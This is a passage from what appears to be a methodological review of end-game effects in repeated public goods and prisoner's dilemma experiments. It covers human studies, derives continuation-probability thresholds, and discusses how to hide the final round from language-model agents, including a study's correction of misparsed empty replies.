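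Andreoni ran the whole experiment twice and added a restart the second time. After round ten, he unexpectedly announced another ten rounds, but he stopped after three because the budget ran out. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 at the restart and had fallen to 5.3 two rounds later. Partners' average contribution returned to just 0.2 tokens below its first-round level, then stayed close to the levels of the original first three rounds.

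People who had simply learned that free-riding earns more would not have returned to high contributions when the game restarted. Andreoni considers the objection that they might have learned the incentives of a single round without learning to reason backwards through ten. In response, he cites a 1986 experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people played a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with a new partner each time. Even after 25 games, cooperation resumed at the start of each new one. Ambrus and Pathak, in *Cooperation over finite horizons*, likewise describe early cooperation followed by decline as a robust pattern, even among experienced players.

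The restart is strong evidence against learning as the main cause, but it can't separate conditional cooperation from strategic play, because ten more rounds give both conditional cooperators and strategic players a reason to contribute again. Comparing Partners with Strangers should separate the two, but the results have not replicated reliably. Croson's *Partners and strangers revisited* (1996) repeated the experiment and found results compatible with strategic play but, again, not with simple learning. Both experiments were small. According to Andreoni and Croson, the replication had 24 participants in fixed groups of four and 24 in reshuffled groups.

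### Decline among conditional cooperators

In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) measured conditional cooperation directly and tested whether it could explain the decline. They used the four-player game from the worked example, with 140 students in Zurich. In one part, each student filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. The experimenters paid the students according to these answers, so a selfish student had a reason to enter zeros. In the other part, the students played ten rounds in groups that changed every round and estimated what the others would contribute. About half the students did the two parts in reverse order, which made no significant difference.

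According to the tables, 55% of the students were conditional cooperators and 23% were free-riders, who would contribute nothing no matter what the others did. Another 12% would match rising contributions up to a point and then give less, and the remaining 10% fitted no pattern. On average, the students' answers correspond to contributing about 1 token plus 0.425 for each token the others contribute, so if the others contribute 8 tokens, the average student contributes only 4.4.

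Over the ten rounds, average contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by 0.64 per round. The students' estimates of what others would contribute also fell but were almost always too high. Each new estimate was roughly a weighted average of the student's previous estimate and what the others had just contributed.

Fischbacher and Gächter then simulated the game to find out which part of this process caused the decline. When simulated players updated their expectations as the students had, but contributed exactly what they expected from others, contributions stayed at the starting level. When simulated players had the students' actual preferences, contributions fell almost as they had in the experiment. Updating expectations alone therefore can't explain the decline. Contributions fall because most people give somewhat less than they expect from others, then lower their expectations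 when they see the smaller total.

Contributions can decline even without free-riders. In a simulation where every player was the same average conditional cooperator, they fell but levelled off towards the end. With the real mix of player types, they kept falling through round ten. The simulated players had no information about when the game would end, so contributions can fall right up to the last round without any strategic withdrawal.

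The simulations use rules fitted to the same experiment, so a good match with its data is less surprising. Because the groups changed every round, the experiment provides little evidence of how much strategic withdrawal would add to the decline in a fixed group.

### When cooperation breaks down

The clearest human evidence on endings comes from prisoner's dilemma experiments in which people play many repeated games, each with a new partner. If people learn to reason backwards from the end, they should defect earlier in each new game. Selten and Stoecker found that people did defect earlier with experience, but in Andreoni and Miller's ten-round games they defected later, with the average first defection moving from round 1.5 in the first game to round 5.5 in the last.

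Embrey and colleagues reanalysed five earlier experiments, with 340 participants in total, and ran a new one with up to 30 games per person. Its games lasted four or eight rounds, and participants knew which. In both versions of the game, each player earned 51 if both cooperated and 39 if both defected. In the easy version, a lone defector earned 63 and the partner 22. In the difficult version, those payoffs were 87 and 5, so defection was more tempting and cooperation riskier.

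| Version | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |

In the eight-round games, experience raised cooperation at the start and lowered it at the end. Embrey and colleagues attribute this to the spread of "threshold strategies". A player using one cooperates until a chosen round, as long as the partner does too, and defects from then on. In the easy eight-round version, 57% of play fitted this description in the first game and 89% in the last. The rest was more haphazard, with players switching back and forth between cooperation and defection.

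With experience, the average first defection came later because haphazard early defections became rarer. This resembles a move away from backward induction, but among pairs who both cooperated in round one, the first defection came earlier with experience. Its most common round moved earlier by about one round for every ten games. If a partner plans to defect from round eight, the best reply is to defect from round seven, and players seem to discover this one step at a time. The process is slow, and in simulations based on each person's estimated learning, some early cooperation survived even after 1,000 easy eight-round games.

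The length of the game affected the first round as well as the last. Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly because there is more to gain from it, rather than because people find it hard to reason back through so many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested this by choosing payoffs that gave the difficult eight-round game and the easy four-round game the same break-even chance of a reciprocating partner, about 41%. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two.

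In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked participants to predict their partners' moves. Participants expected play to develop differently in games with a fixed length than in games with an indefinite one, and their predictions were generally accurate.

### Consequences for experiments with language models

A fall in contributions in a game with a known end does not by itself show that players are reasoning about the end. Andreoni notes that earlier experimenters had seen contributions decay whether or not participants knew the number of rounds. The students in Zurich went from contributing about 8 tokens to about 2 in groups that changed every round. If four copies of a language model were told that the game has ten rounds and showed the same decline, a researcher might conclude that they were planning for the ending when they were only responding to the latest total.

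The most direct way to test whether knowing the last round lowers contributions is to run the same game without telling the agents when it ends, then compare the same rounds in both versions using a statistic that removes the ordinary decay. Both versions should have the same actual length. Comparing a known ten-round game with a much longer hidden one would mix the effect of knowing the end with the effect of having more to gain from cooperation.

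Andreoni's two manipulations are also easy to use with language-model agents. A program can reshuffle the agents into new groups after every round and tell them so. If contributions still fall as much in the last rounds as they do in fixed groups, strategic withdrawal is an unlikely explanation. The experimenter can also restart the game by adding one line to the prompt after round ten. If contributions then return to their first-round level, the agents had not simply learned to free-ride.

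Language-model agents may not show the decline in contributions seen in human players. The contributions of Teo's models mostly stayed flat or rose over the rounds, and when contributions are flat, even a small cut in round ten is easy to see. An agent that contributes nothing from round one behaves exactly as backward induction predicts, but its contributions alone can't show whether it worked backwards from round ten or never considered the later rounds.

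People in the prisoner's dilemma experiments took many games to settle into a clear pattern of early cooperation and late defection. If a language model plays 30 games with a fresh prompt each time, it plays every one as a first game, without experience of the others. To study how its end-game behaviour changes with experience, the researcher has to include the earlier games in the prompt.

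## Ways to end the game, and what each does to incentives

A researcher can tell players which round is last, keep it secret or leave it to chance. The table compares five ending rules for players who care only about their own earnings. The last column gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a game theory benchmark in which every part of a player's plan, including any threat, is worth carrying out when the time comes.

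| Ending rule | What players can work out about the end | What they do in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Known horizon | The exact last round | Contribute nothing in any round |
| Withheld horizon | Nothing beyond their own guesses | Depends on the guesses |
| Claim of indefinite play, with a fixed stop | There is no last round, if they believe the claim | Anything from nothing to full contribution, if they believe it |
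| Random stopping with a stated δ | The chance of another round, which never changes | Contribute nothing, or also contribute fully if δ is high enough |
| Length drawn from a stated range | The latest possible round | Contribute nothing in any round |

### What players can infer about the end

A known horizon leads to zero contributions by backward induction, but only if the last round is common knowledge. Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2012), in *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end*, gave one player the true number of rounds and the other that number minus five. A player who sees 10 knows that the game lasts either 10 or 15 rounds. Both players know that the game will end, and each knows that the other knows this. Even so, cooperating until the second-last round becomes an equilibrium alongside constant defection.

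When the horizon is withheld, the prediction depends on how long each player expects the game to last. Dal Bó (2005) points out in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* that the experimenter can't control these expectations and that the players don't know one another's. A player who expects one more round has much less reason to contribute than one who expects fifty, even though both have read the same instructions.

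Researchers can easily apply the wrong benchmark to a game with a hidden ending. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, in which language models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The earlier version described a length drawn from 7 to 15 rounds, with a known upper limit, and compared the models' cooperation with the backward-induction prediction. But every game lasted exactly 15 rounds, and the prompts gave the current round number but no information about the end. The correction drops the backward-induction benchmark because players who think the game is likely enough to continue can cooperate in equilibrium.

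Some designs give players partial information about when the game will end. Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, told one set of participants that the game would last at least 22 rounds, then stopped it after 28. These players knew the game would not end before round 22 but had to guess how long it would continue after that.

The claim that play continues indefinitely is false, and players have good reason to doubt it. Normann and Wallace cite an argument by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich that nobody can run an endless game in a laboratory, because participants know the experimenter will have to stop. Players who believe the claim expect another round after every round, so a defector can lose the benefits of cooperation forever, and full contribution can be an equilibrium whenever r is above 1. Players who doubt it have to guess when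 play will stop, as they do when the horizon is withheld. "Indefinitely" can also mean that nobody has decided when the game will end. The researcher therefore doesn't know which game the players think they are in, and has deceived anyone who took the claim literally.

Random stopping needs no deception, because the researcher tells players the actual probability of another round, δ, and uses a die or a computer after each round to determine whether play continues. The chance of another round is the same after round 50 as after round 1, so the expected number of remaining rounds doesn't fall as play goes on, as it would with a known horizon.

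The argument that no game can be endless applies to random stopping too. If everyone knows that the researcher would never go past, for example, round 100, then backward induction can start from there. But the expected amounts at stake are tiny, because at δ = 0.9 only about 3 games in 100,000 would get that far. Practical limits can come much sooner. In *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024) used a die that gave each group a 5/6 chance of another round. Three of the 15 groups played for so long that the experimenters cut the chance of another round to 1/6 after round 10 or 11.

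Dal Bó accepts that participants may privately doubt how long an experimenter will continue, but argues that raising δ still raises their expectation of another round, as long as those doubts don't change much. He cites an experiment in which Murnighan and Roth asked participants how likely they thought at least two more rounds were. The participants' estimates rose strongly with the stated probability.

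### How high δ has to be

Random stopping makes full contribution possible only if players expect enough future rounds to cancel the gain from defecting. In the four-player game with r = 1.6, a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute everything earns 12 more that round than by contributing. Suppose everyone responds to any defection by contributing nothing for the rest of the game (the grim trigger). Each player then earns 20 per round instead of 32, so the defector loses 12 in every later round. Defecting therefore brings no net gain if the defector expects at least one more round on average.

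The average number of further rounds is δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ). This is 1 when δ = 0.5, so 0.5 is the lowest continuation probability at which this group can sustain full contribution.

The same comparison works for any group size and multiplication factor. For each token withheld, the defector gains 1 − r/N now and loses r − 1 in each later round. Contributing is at least as good as defecting if:

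1 − r/N ≤ (r − 1) × δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by N(1 − δ) and collecting the terms with δ gives N − r ≤ δ × r(N − 1). The lowest δ that satisfies this is:

δ* = (N − r) / (r(N − 1))

The endowment cancels out, so δ* is the same for 1 token as for 20. δ* also stays the same if the group agrees to contribute only half its tokens, because the gain and the loss both halve.

| Group size and multiplier | N | r | δ* |
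|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and colleagues, Teo | 4 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| Long and Teplica | 2 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Huynh and colleagues, low r | 3 | 1.1 | 0.86 |
| Huynh and colleagues, middle r | 3 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Huynh and colleagues, high r | 3 | 2.9 | 0.02 |

These thresholds would apply if researchers ran the same games with random stopping. At r = 1.1, a defector loses 0.1 tokens per later round for each token withheld, so the game must last more than six further rounds on average for the loss to outweigh the immediate gain of 0.63. At r = 2.9, almost any chance of another round is enough for the loss to outweigh the gain.

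Increasing the group size can raise or lower the threshold, depending on what the researcher holds constant. If the game grows from four players to eight and r stays at 1.6, δ* rises from 0.50 to 0.57. If r also doubles, keeping the MPCR at 0.4, δ* falls to 0.21, because a defector now loses the contributions of seven other players instead of three.

The formula holds only if players get a fresh endowment each round and can't punish or reward one another directly. It therefore doesn't apply to the experiment by Hu and colleagues, where wealth carried over, or to *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where agents could impose sanctions. Sanctions let players lower a defector's payoff while still contributing to the public good. The formula also requires that players can detect a shortfall in contributions, though they don't need to know who caused it.

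Without sanctions, no punishment is harsher than the grim trigger, because a player can always keep the endowment. More forgiving strategies need a higher δ, and some can't deter defection at all. In the four-player game, if the group stops contributing for one round after a defection, the defector gains 12 tokens immediately and loses 12 in the next round only if that round takes place. Defection is therefore profitable at any δ below 1. Stopping for two rounds deters it only if δ is at least 0.62.

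### Why cooperation above δ* is not guaranteed

Contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every δ, because a player can't do better by contributing alone if the others never will. When δ is above δ*, full contribution is also an equilibrium, as are many outcomes in between, and theory doesn't predict which will occur, so an agent that contributes nothing at δ = 0.9 hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

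Dal Bó's experiment shows that people cooperate more when δ is high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, but that they often still defect. His participants played prisoner's dilemmas with two versions of the payoffs. At δ = 0.5, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in only one version. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds in that version and in 3% of rounds in the other. At δ = 0.75, mutual cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions, yet it occurred in only 21% and 26% of rounds, while both players defected in nearly half. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) reports the same general pattern across many experiments.

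Part of the explanation is strategic uncertainty, the risk of contributing when others might not. Suppose each of the other three players in the four-player group either follows the grim trigger or never contributes. A player who starts by contributing loses 12 tokens if even one of the others never contributes, but gains in the long run if all three follow the grim trigger. The table shows how likely the player must think cooperation is for contributing to break even.

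| δ | Average number of rounds | Required chance that all three cooperate | Required chance for each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% | 48% |

At δ = 0.6, full contribution is an equilibrium, but a player would have to be very confident that the others will contribute before doing so. In Long and Teplica's two-player game at δ = 0.8, a player needs only an 8% chance that the other will cooperate, because there is just one other player and the loss from being wrong is small.

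Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, tested the effect of group size separately from the threshold. They ran prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, with payoffs that gave every group size the same minimum δ. People still cooperated less in larger groups, which Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute to strategic uncertainty. Cooperation also fell sharply when players could choose intermediate levels instead of only cooperating or defecting. Most public goods games allow intermediate contributions, so thresholds and cooperation rates from two-choice games may be too optimistic for them. However, players in these experiments could change their choices at any moment, while players in the usual public goods game decide once per round.

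### A length drawn from a stated range

Unlike random stopping, drawing the length at random from a stated range means that players can reach a round they know is the last. If they know that the game lasts between 7 and 15 rounds, with each length equally likely, they can't be sure in round 10 that the game is about to end, but they can be in round 15.

In any round t from 7 to 15, there are 16 − t game lengths still possible, and all but one include another round. The chance of another round is therefore (15 − t)/(16 − t). The table compares this game with random stopping at δ = 10/11, which has the same average length of 11 rounds.

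| Round | Chance of another round, range 7–15 | Average further rounds, range 7–15 | Average further rounds, random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 7 | 8/9 | 4 | 10 |
| 11 | 4/5 | 2 | 10 |
| 14 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Backward induction therefore applies again, starting from round 15. After round 14 there is an even chance of a round 15, but selfish players will contribute nothing in it, whatever happened earlier. The only equilibrium is zero contributions in every round, as in a game with a known length of 15.

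Even players who don't reason this far have less and less reason to contribute. In the four-player game, someone who believes the others would cooperate through round 15 still gains by defecting in round 14, because the immediate gain is 12 tokens and the expected loss is only 6. A fall in contributions towards round 15 could therefore be a response to having fewer possible rounds left, even though the players in most of these games never know they are in the last round.

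A stated range can still be useful because it keeps every game to a manageable length, and if a game stops at round 9, the players don't know during that round that it is the last. But the theory of infinitely repeated games can't justify late cooperation under a stated range, because the upper limit rules out cooperation in equilibrium. Capping a random-stopping game at, say, 20 rounds has the same effect if the players know about the cap.

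### How random stopping changes the length

Under random stopping, the average number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), counting the first. A game with δ = 0.8 lasts 5 rounds on average, and one with δ = 0.9 lasts 10. Raising δ therefore makes the game longer on average and makes another round more likely at each point, and either change could raise contributions. The natural choice for comparison with a known ten-round game is δ = 0.9, which gives the same average length and is well above the four-player threshold of 0.5.

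Game lengths still vary when the averages match. At δ = 0.9, one game in ten ends after the first round, half are over by round seven, and about one in eight continues past round 20. Few games provide data on the later rounds, which makes endings harder to analyze.

Shrinking the payoffs from round to round separates a game's expected length from the weight of future payoffs. Dal Bó describes an experiment by Feinberg and Husted that kept the continuation probability fixed and varied how much the payoffs shrank. If the continuation probability δ is 0.9 and every payoff falls by 10% per round, future earnings count as much as they would at δ = 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9) with constant payoffs, but the game still lasts ten rounds on average. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared random stopping with other methods that break the link between length and discounting. Even when future payoffs counted the same,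 people defected more and used the grim trigger less if they expected a longer interaction. Shrinking payoffs is risky in experiments with language models, because Han and colleagues found that some models cooperate at very different rates when the payoff scale changes.

### Human experiments on ending rules

Dal Bó compared random and known endings with the same average length. His 390 participants, all UCLA undergraduates, played a series of prisoner's dilemma games, with a new partner for each game. Some played games with a known length of one, two or four rounds. Others played games in which a die roll determined after each round whether to continue. The probability of continuing, δ, was 0, 0.5 or 0.75, which gives the same average lengths. The table shows cooperation rates in the longest games, excluding each participant's first three games.

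| Round | Random stopping, δ = 0.75 | Known four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 35% |
| 2 | 41% | 22% |
| 3 | 39% | 19% |
| 4 | 35% | 11% |

In the last of the four known rounds, people cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games, where the rate was 9% to 10%. The random ending prevented this final drop and also raised cooperation in round one, when both groups of players expected four rounds on average. Overestimating the game's length is unlikely to explain the higher cooperation, because in an additional experiment about 93% of participants estimated the average length of a randomly ending game correctly or too low.

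Public goods experiments give less support for a higher starting level. Anderson and colleagues put 180 students at William & Mary into fixed groups of four, with 5 tokens per round and an MPCR of 0.5. For these payoffs δ* is 0.33, far below the continuation probability of 5/6 in the randomly ending games. One third of the groups knew they would play 6 rounds, the average length under random stopping, and another third knew they would play 11, the length of the longest randomly ending game. Each group played only one game.

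| Round | Known 6 rounds | Known 11 rounds | Random stopping | Groups left under random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 15 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.92 | 13 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.23 | 1.83 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 5 |
| 9 | – | 1.42 | 2.44 | 4 |
| 11 | – | 0.48 | 2.67 | 3 |

Contributions did not differ significantly between the two sets of groups in any of the first five rounds. In round six, they fell in the groups that knew the game was ending, while the groups with 11 rounds kept contributing about 2 tokens per player and cut sharply later. This is good evidence that the drop follows the known ending and not a particular round number.

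Anderson and colleagues report an average contribution over all rounds of 2.72 tokens with random stopping and 2.07 with a known end, a significant difference. That comparison favours random stopping because ten of its 15 groups had finished by round five, so its average draws mostly on early rounds, when contributions are higher. Comparing the same rounds avoids this problem, but only three randomly ending groups were left by round 11. The remaining groups had not been unusually cooperative at the start, since they contributed less in round three than the groups that stopped early.

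Two earlier public goods experiments found no significant overall difference in contributions between known and random endings. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Tan and Wei (2014) that used groups of five and compared a known ending after ten rounds with random stopping at δ = 0.9. Average contributions were similar, but they fell steeply in the late rounds only when the ending was known. Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues (2017), in *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games*, compared a known ending after five rounds with random stopping at δ = 0.8, in groups of two and four. Each participant played 15 games, changing groups between games. Random stopping didn't significantly affect contributions overall, but it raised average contributions in the four-player condition most similar to the one at William & Mary.

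The payoffs may explain some of this variation. Lugovskyy and colleagues used MPCRs of 0.3 and 0.6. With four players and an MPCR of 0.3, δ* is 0.78, so a δ of 0.8 barely makes full contribution possible and leaves it very risky. At an MPCR of 0.6, δ* is only 0.22. But the threshold can't explain Tan and Wei's result, because their continuation probability of 0.9 was well above the δ* of 0.25 given by their MPCR of 0.5.

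*When does the game end* (González, Güth and Levati, 2005) also found that average contributions in a public goods game did not change significantly when participants lacked exact, shared information about the last round. But giving players different information about the game's length made end-round effects less frequent. This fits the idea that hiding the end changes the last few rounds more than the rest of the game.

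Normann and Wallace are often on the same side of this disagreement, but their data are less clear than their conclusion. They had 80 students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in fixed pairs, with ten pairs for each of four endings. One group knew the game would last exactly 22 rounds, and another knew only that it would last at least 22. The other two groups knew that the game could continue after round 22, with a probability of 1/6 in one group and 5/6 in the other. Cooperation was an equilibrium only with the higher probability. The rates below are calculated from their published totals.

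| Ending | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, 22 rounds | 44% | 27% |
| Unknown, at least 22 rounds | 49% | 67% |
| Random after round 22, probability 1/6 | 62% | 48% |
| Random after round 22, probability 5/6 | 62% | 55% |

Only the known ending produced a significant drop in cooperation in the last three rounds. Normann and Wallace conclude that the ending rule has no significant effect on overall cooperation. But even before round 20, pairs with random endings cooperated 18 percentage points more than pairs with a known ending, so the final drop accounts for little of the overall gap. Each condition had ten pairs, some of which cooperated almost always and others almost never, so a difference of this size could be real or due to chance. The two random endings produced nearly identical behaviour although their continuation probabilities were very different, which suggests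 that these players weren't calculating thresholds.

They recommend choosing an ending for practical reasons, and note that researchers who use a known horizon usually test for end-round effects and discard the affected rounds. That advice is sensible for a study of punishment or communication, but a study of endings needs those rounds.

By contrast, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) found that when people played a prisoner's dilemma in nearly continuous time, cooperation was easier to achieve and sustain with a fixed, known duration than with a random one. End-round effects appeared, but players postponed them as they gained experience. If players can respond to a defection almost at once, a defector profits only briefly and has little reason to stop cooperating long before the end. Most experiments with language models use separate rounds, so this exception is unlikely to apply to them.

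Players' experience may explain why the studies with separate rounds disagree about averages. According to Anderson and colleagues, the published version of the survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette concludes that people generally cooperate more with random endings, and that the difference grows as they play more games. In the first game of Dal Bó's experiment, cooperation was 40% with a random ending (δ = 0.75) and 32% with four known rounds. By the tenth game, it had risen to 46% with the random ending and fallen to 21% with the known one, where players had learned to defect.

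This can't be the whole explanation, since Lugovskyy and colleagues found no overall difference even with 15 games per person. The length of earlier games may also matter. Anderson and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the same data by Mengel and colleagues, who found that people contributed more after longer games. If the first few randomly ending games happen to be short, people could contribute less in later ones.

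The length of the game also affects the average contribution. Suppose a known ending lowers contributions by 10 tokens in each of the last two rounds and changes nothing else. The average then falls by 4 tokens in a five-round game but by only 1 token in a 20-round game. A small study could easily detect the first difference and miss the second, even though the players behaved the same way at the end of both games.

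For language models that start every game with a fresh prompt, the most relevant human results come from people's first or only games. In those games, contributions usually start at similar levels under the different ending rules and diverge as a known ending approaches. If a model instead contributes much more under a hidden ending from round one, it is probably reacting to how the prompt describes the game's length, because no player has yet been able to respond to the others' choices.

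## Keeping the last round hidden from a language model

An agent learns about the ending mainly from its prompt, but a separate program stops the game, and the prompt can differ from what the program does. After choosing an ending rule, a researcher has to state it correctly in the prompt, make the program follow it, and keep the program's settings out of the text that agents receive.

### Wordings in use

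The simplest wording gives the current round but not the total number of rounds. The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where seven agents played 15 rounds, begin "You are participating in a public goods game in Round", followed by the number. They then give the payoff rules, the agent's accumulated earnings and up to five rounds of history. The printed prompts don't include the total, but they abridge some of the rules, so anyone reusing the design should also check the published code.

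Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, also withheld the number of rounds. They had four small models play ten-round, two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each round's prompt reported earlier moves and payoffs, and in half of the games the players exchanged a short message before moving.

In *The Memory Curse*, the prompts told agents that each round had a high chance, such as 99%, of being followed by another. They also told agents to aim for long-term total rewards, so any cooperation that followed can't be attributed to the stated probability alone.

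A prompt can also state that the ending is hidden, or claim that the game continues indefinitely. The table gives an example of each for a program that always stops after round ten.

| Example wording | What the agent has to guess | True if the program always stops after round ten? |
|---|---|---|
| "This is round 7." | Everything about the length | Yes |
| "This is round 7. We will not announce the last round in advance." | When the game will end | Yes |
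| "This is round 7. After every round there is a 90% chance of another." | Nothing, if it believes the statement | No |
| "This is round 7. The game continues indefinitely." | What "indefinitely" means and whether to believe it | No, if taken literally |

"Nobody knows which round will be the last" is a riskier version of the second wording, because the researcher does know if the game's length is fixed in advance.

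A prompt that mentions an ending without identifying the last round is a better baseline for measuring the effect of a known horizon than a prompt that doesn't mention an ending. Adding "the game lasts 10 rounds" to a prompt with no mention of an ending both reminds the agent that the game will end and identifies the last round, and either could lower contributions. If both prompts mention an ending and only one identifies the last round, the difference in contributions is closer to the effect of knowing when the game ends.

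### What silence leaves to the model

When the number of rounds is hidden, each model has to supply its own belief about the length, so different models may in effect play different games. Suppose two models play the four-player game with r = 1.6, and both maximize only their own earnings. One assumes that such games last ten rounds, so it contributes nothing in round ten. The other assumes a 90% chance of another round after each one, well above the 0.5 threshold for sustaining cooperation, so it may contribute all 20 tokens if it expects the others to do the same. A researcher who compared their contributions might call the second model more cooperative, although the two differ only in their beliefs about the game's length.

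A model's estimate of how many rounds remain can also change as the game goes on. If it gives equal probability to 10 and 20 rounds, the expected number of rounds after the current one is 14 in round 1 but only 5 in round 10. If round 11 takes place, the shorter game is ruled out and the number rises to 9. The model's contributions might therefore dip in round 10 and then recover, even if only the round number and the history change in the prompt.

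A stated probability removes much of this variation, provided that the models understand and believe it. Telling the models nothing about the ending is still reasonable in a study of agents that will work together without any information about when they will stop. But the result then depends on both a model's willingness to contribute and its guess about the game's length, so the researcher needs some evidence about the guess.

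### How agents could learn or guess the ending

A prompt that never mentions the total number of rounds can still contain clues to it. In the table, "documented" means only that a published design contains the feature, not that agents acted on it.

| Clue | How it could reveal the ending | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Round counter | The agent compares the current round with the length it expects | Counter documented, effect plausible |
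| Total left in a template | "Round 10 of 10" identifies the last round | Deliberate use documented, accidental use plausible |
| Variable names and settings | Game data pasted into the prompt includes a maximum number of rounds | Plausible |
| Changed final prompt | The last prompt omits a line about the next round | Plausible |
| Repeated games of one length | An agent that can see nine earlier ten-round games expects the next to last ten rounds too | Plausible |
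| Customary length | The model has learned from its training text that such games often last 10 or 20 rounds | Convention of ten rounds documented, guessing plausible |
| Messages and saved reasoning | One agent's guess reaches other agents or returns in its own later prompts | Channels documented, spread of guesses plausible |

In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's study, the prisoner's dilemma prompt showed only the current round. Their template for a bluffing game also showed the total number of rounds, because players of that game were supposed to know its length. A researcher who copies such a template for a game with a hidden ending could easily leave the total in.

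Removing the round counter only partly helps, because an agent that sees the full history can count the rounds. It's better to keep the counter in every condition, because agents told how many rounds there are need it to recognise the last one.

Saved reasoning is a less obvious way for a guess about the last round to enter an agent's prompt. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gave each agent its explanations from the previous five rounds as part of its history. If an agent wrote in round six that the game would probably last ten rounds, it could read that guess again in each of the next five rounds.

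The usual number of rounds is the hardest clue to remove, because it comes from the model's training rather than the prompt. Andreoni, Herrmann and colleagues, and Fischbacher and Gächter all used ten rounds, and *The Memory Curse* notes that earlier studies of language models in repeated games typically used no more than ten. If a game with a hidden ending also stops after ten rounds, an agent that guesses the usual number will be right.

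Agents that aren't told a game's length may still guess that it ends after ten rounds. To detect such guesses, researchers could run the hidden games for 13 rounds and compare only the first ten with a game that agents know will last ten rounds. The games would differ slightly in length, but agents that don't know the length can't respond to the extra rounds in advance. If contributions dipped in round ten and then recovered, that would suggest the agents had expected the game to end there.

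A low contribution in round ten alone is weaker evidence that an agent expected the game to end there. Lorè and colleagues found that, in prisoner's dilemmas without messages, 80% of Qwen agents and 86% of Granite agents switched moves after every round. An agent that starts by cooperating and then alternates will defect in round ten whatever it believes about the ending.

### The correction by Pechon-Elkins and Chun

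Pechon-Elkins and Chun rechecked their raw transcripts and found that they had described the ending incorrectly and had recorded missing answers as moves. In their study, seven models played 400 repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 5 and the other earned nothing. The players could exchange messages before each move.

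The first error was that the paper described a game of random length with a known upper limit, while the program ran 15 rounds and kept that number hidden. The correction therefore drops the comparison with backward induction.

The mismatch also affects a statistic that the corrected version retains. Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted a parameter measuring how closely each model's moves followed a formula for expected payoffs, and it was about zero for all six models with usable data in this game. The formula includes the number of rounds remaining, which the players could not know. Pechon-Elkins and Chun already warn against treating the parameter as a measure of rationality, and this is another reason not to.

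The second error came from limiting each reply to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments models produce). Models that reason before answering could use all of these on hidden reasoning and return an empty reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the parser recorded empty replies as defections without flagging them. This happened in 1,498 of the 1,920 moves by Moonshot's reasoning model Kimi K2 and in 19 moves by GPT-5-mini.

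Kimi K2's recorded cooperation fell from 77% to 5% over the game. The first version interpreted this as strategic timing of defection, but the correction withdraws that claim. The table compares the cooperation rate among non-empty replies with the rate when empty replies are counted as defections. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Rounds | Cooperation in non-empty replies | Cooperation with empty replies as defections | Share of empty replies |
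|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 94.5% | 89.7% | 5.1% |
| 3–4 | 95.4% | 85.9% | 9.9% |
| 5–6 | 93.8% | 82.0% | 12.6% |
| 7–8 | 93.0% | 79.5% | 14.5% |
| 9–10 | 89.4% | 76.1% | 14.9% |
| 11–15 | 89.5% | 76.0% | 15.1% |

The faulty series falls by almost 14 percentage points and looks much like the decay in human groups, but the corrected series falls by only 5. Empty replies became more common as the games went on, perhaps because longer histories led to longer reasoning. In the last five rounds, more than 90% of Kimi K2's replies were empty.

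Empty and truncated replies may still distort the corrected figures. Dropping an empty reply removes the false defection from the average, but the opponent still saw that defection and may have retaliated. Some of the remaining decline could therefore be a response to moves that no model chose. The corrected series also includes moves that the parser recovered from the reasoning text of truncated Gemini 2.5 Flash replies. About 77% of that model's moves in this game passed a stricter test of whether the recorded move matches the reply.

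The corrected figures show little sign that the agents anticipated the end. Cooperation was the same in rounds 11–15 as in rounds 9–10, although an average over five rounds could hide a fall in the last one. Cooperation had fallen earlier, from 93.0% to 89.4%, at about the point where a model expecting ten rounds would cooperate less, but retaliation against the false defections is at least as likely an explanation.

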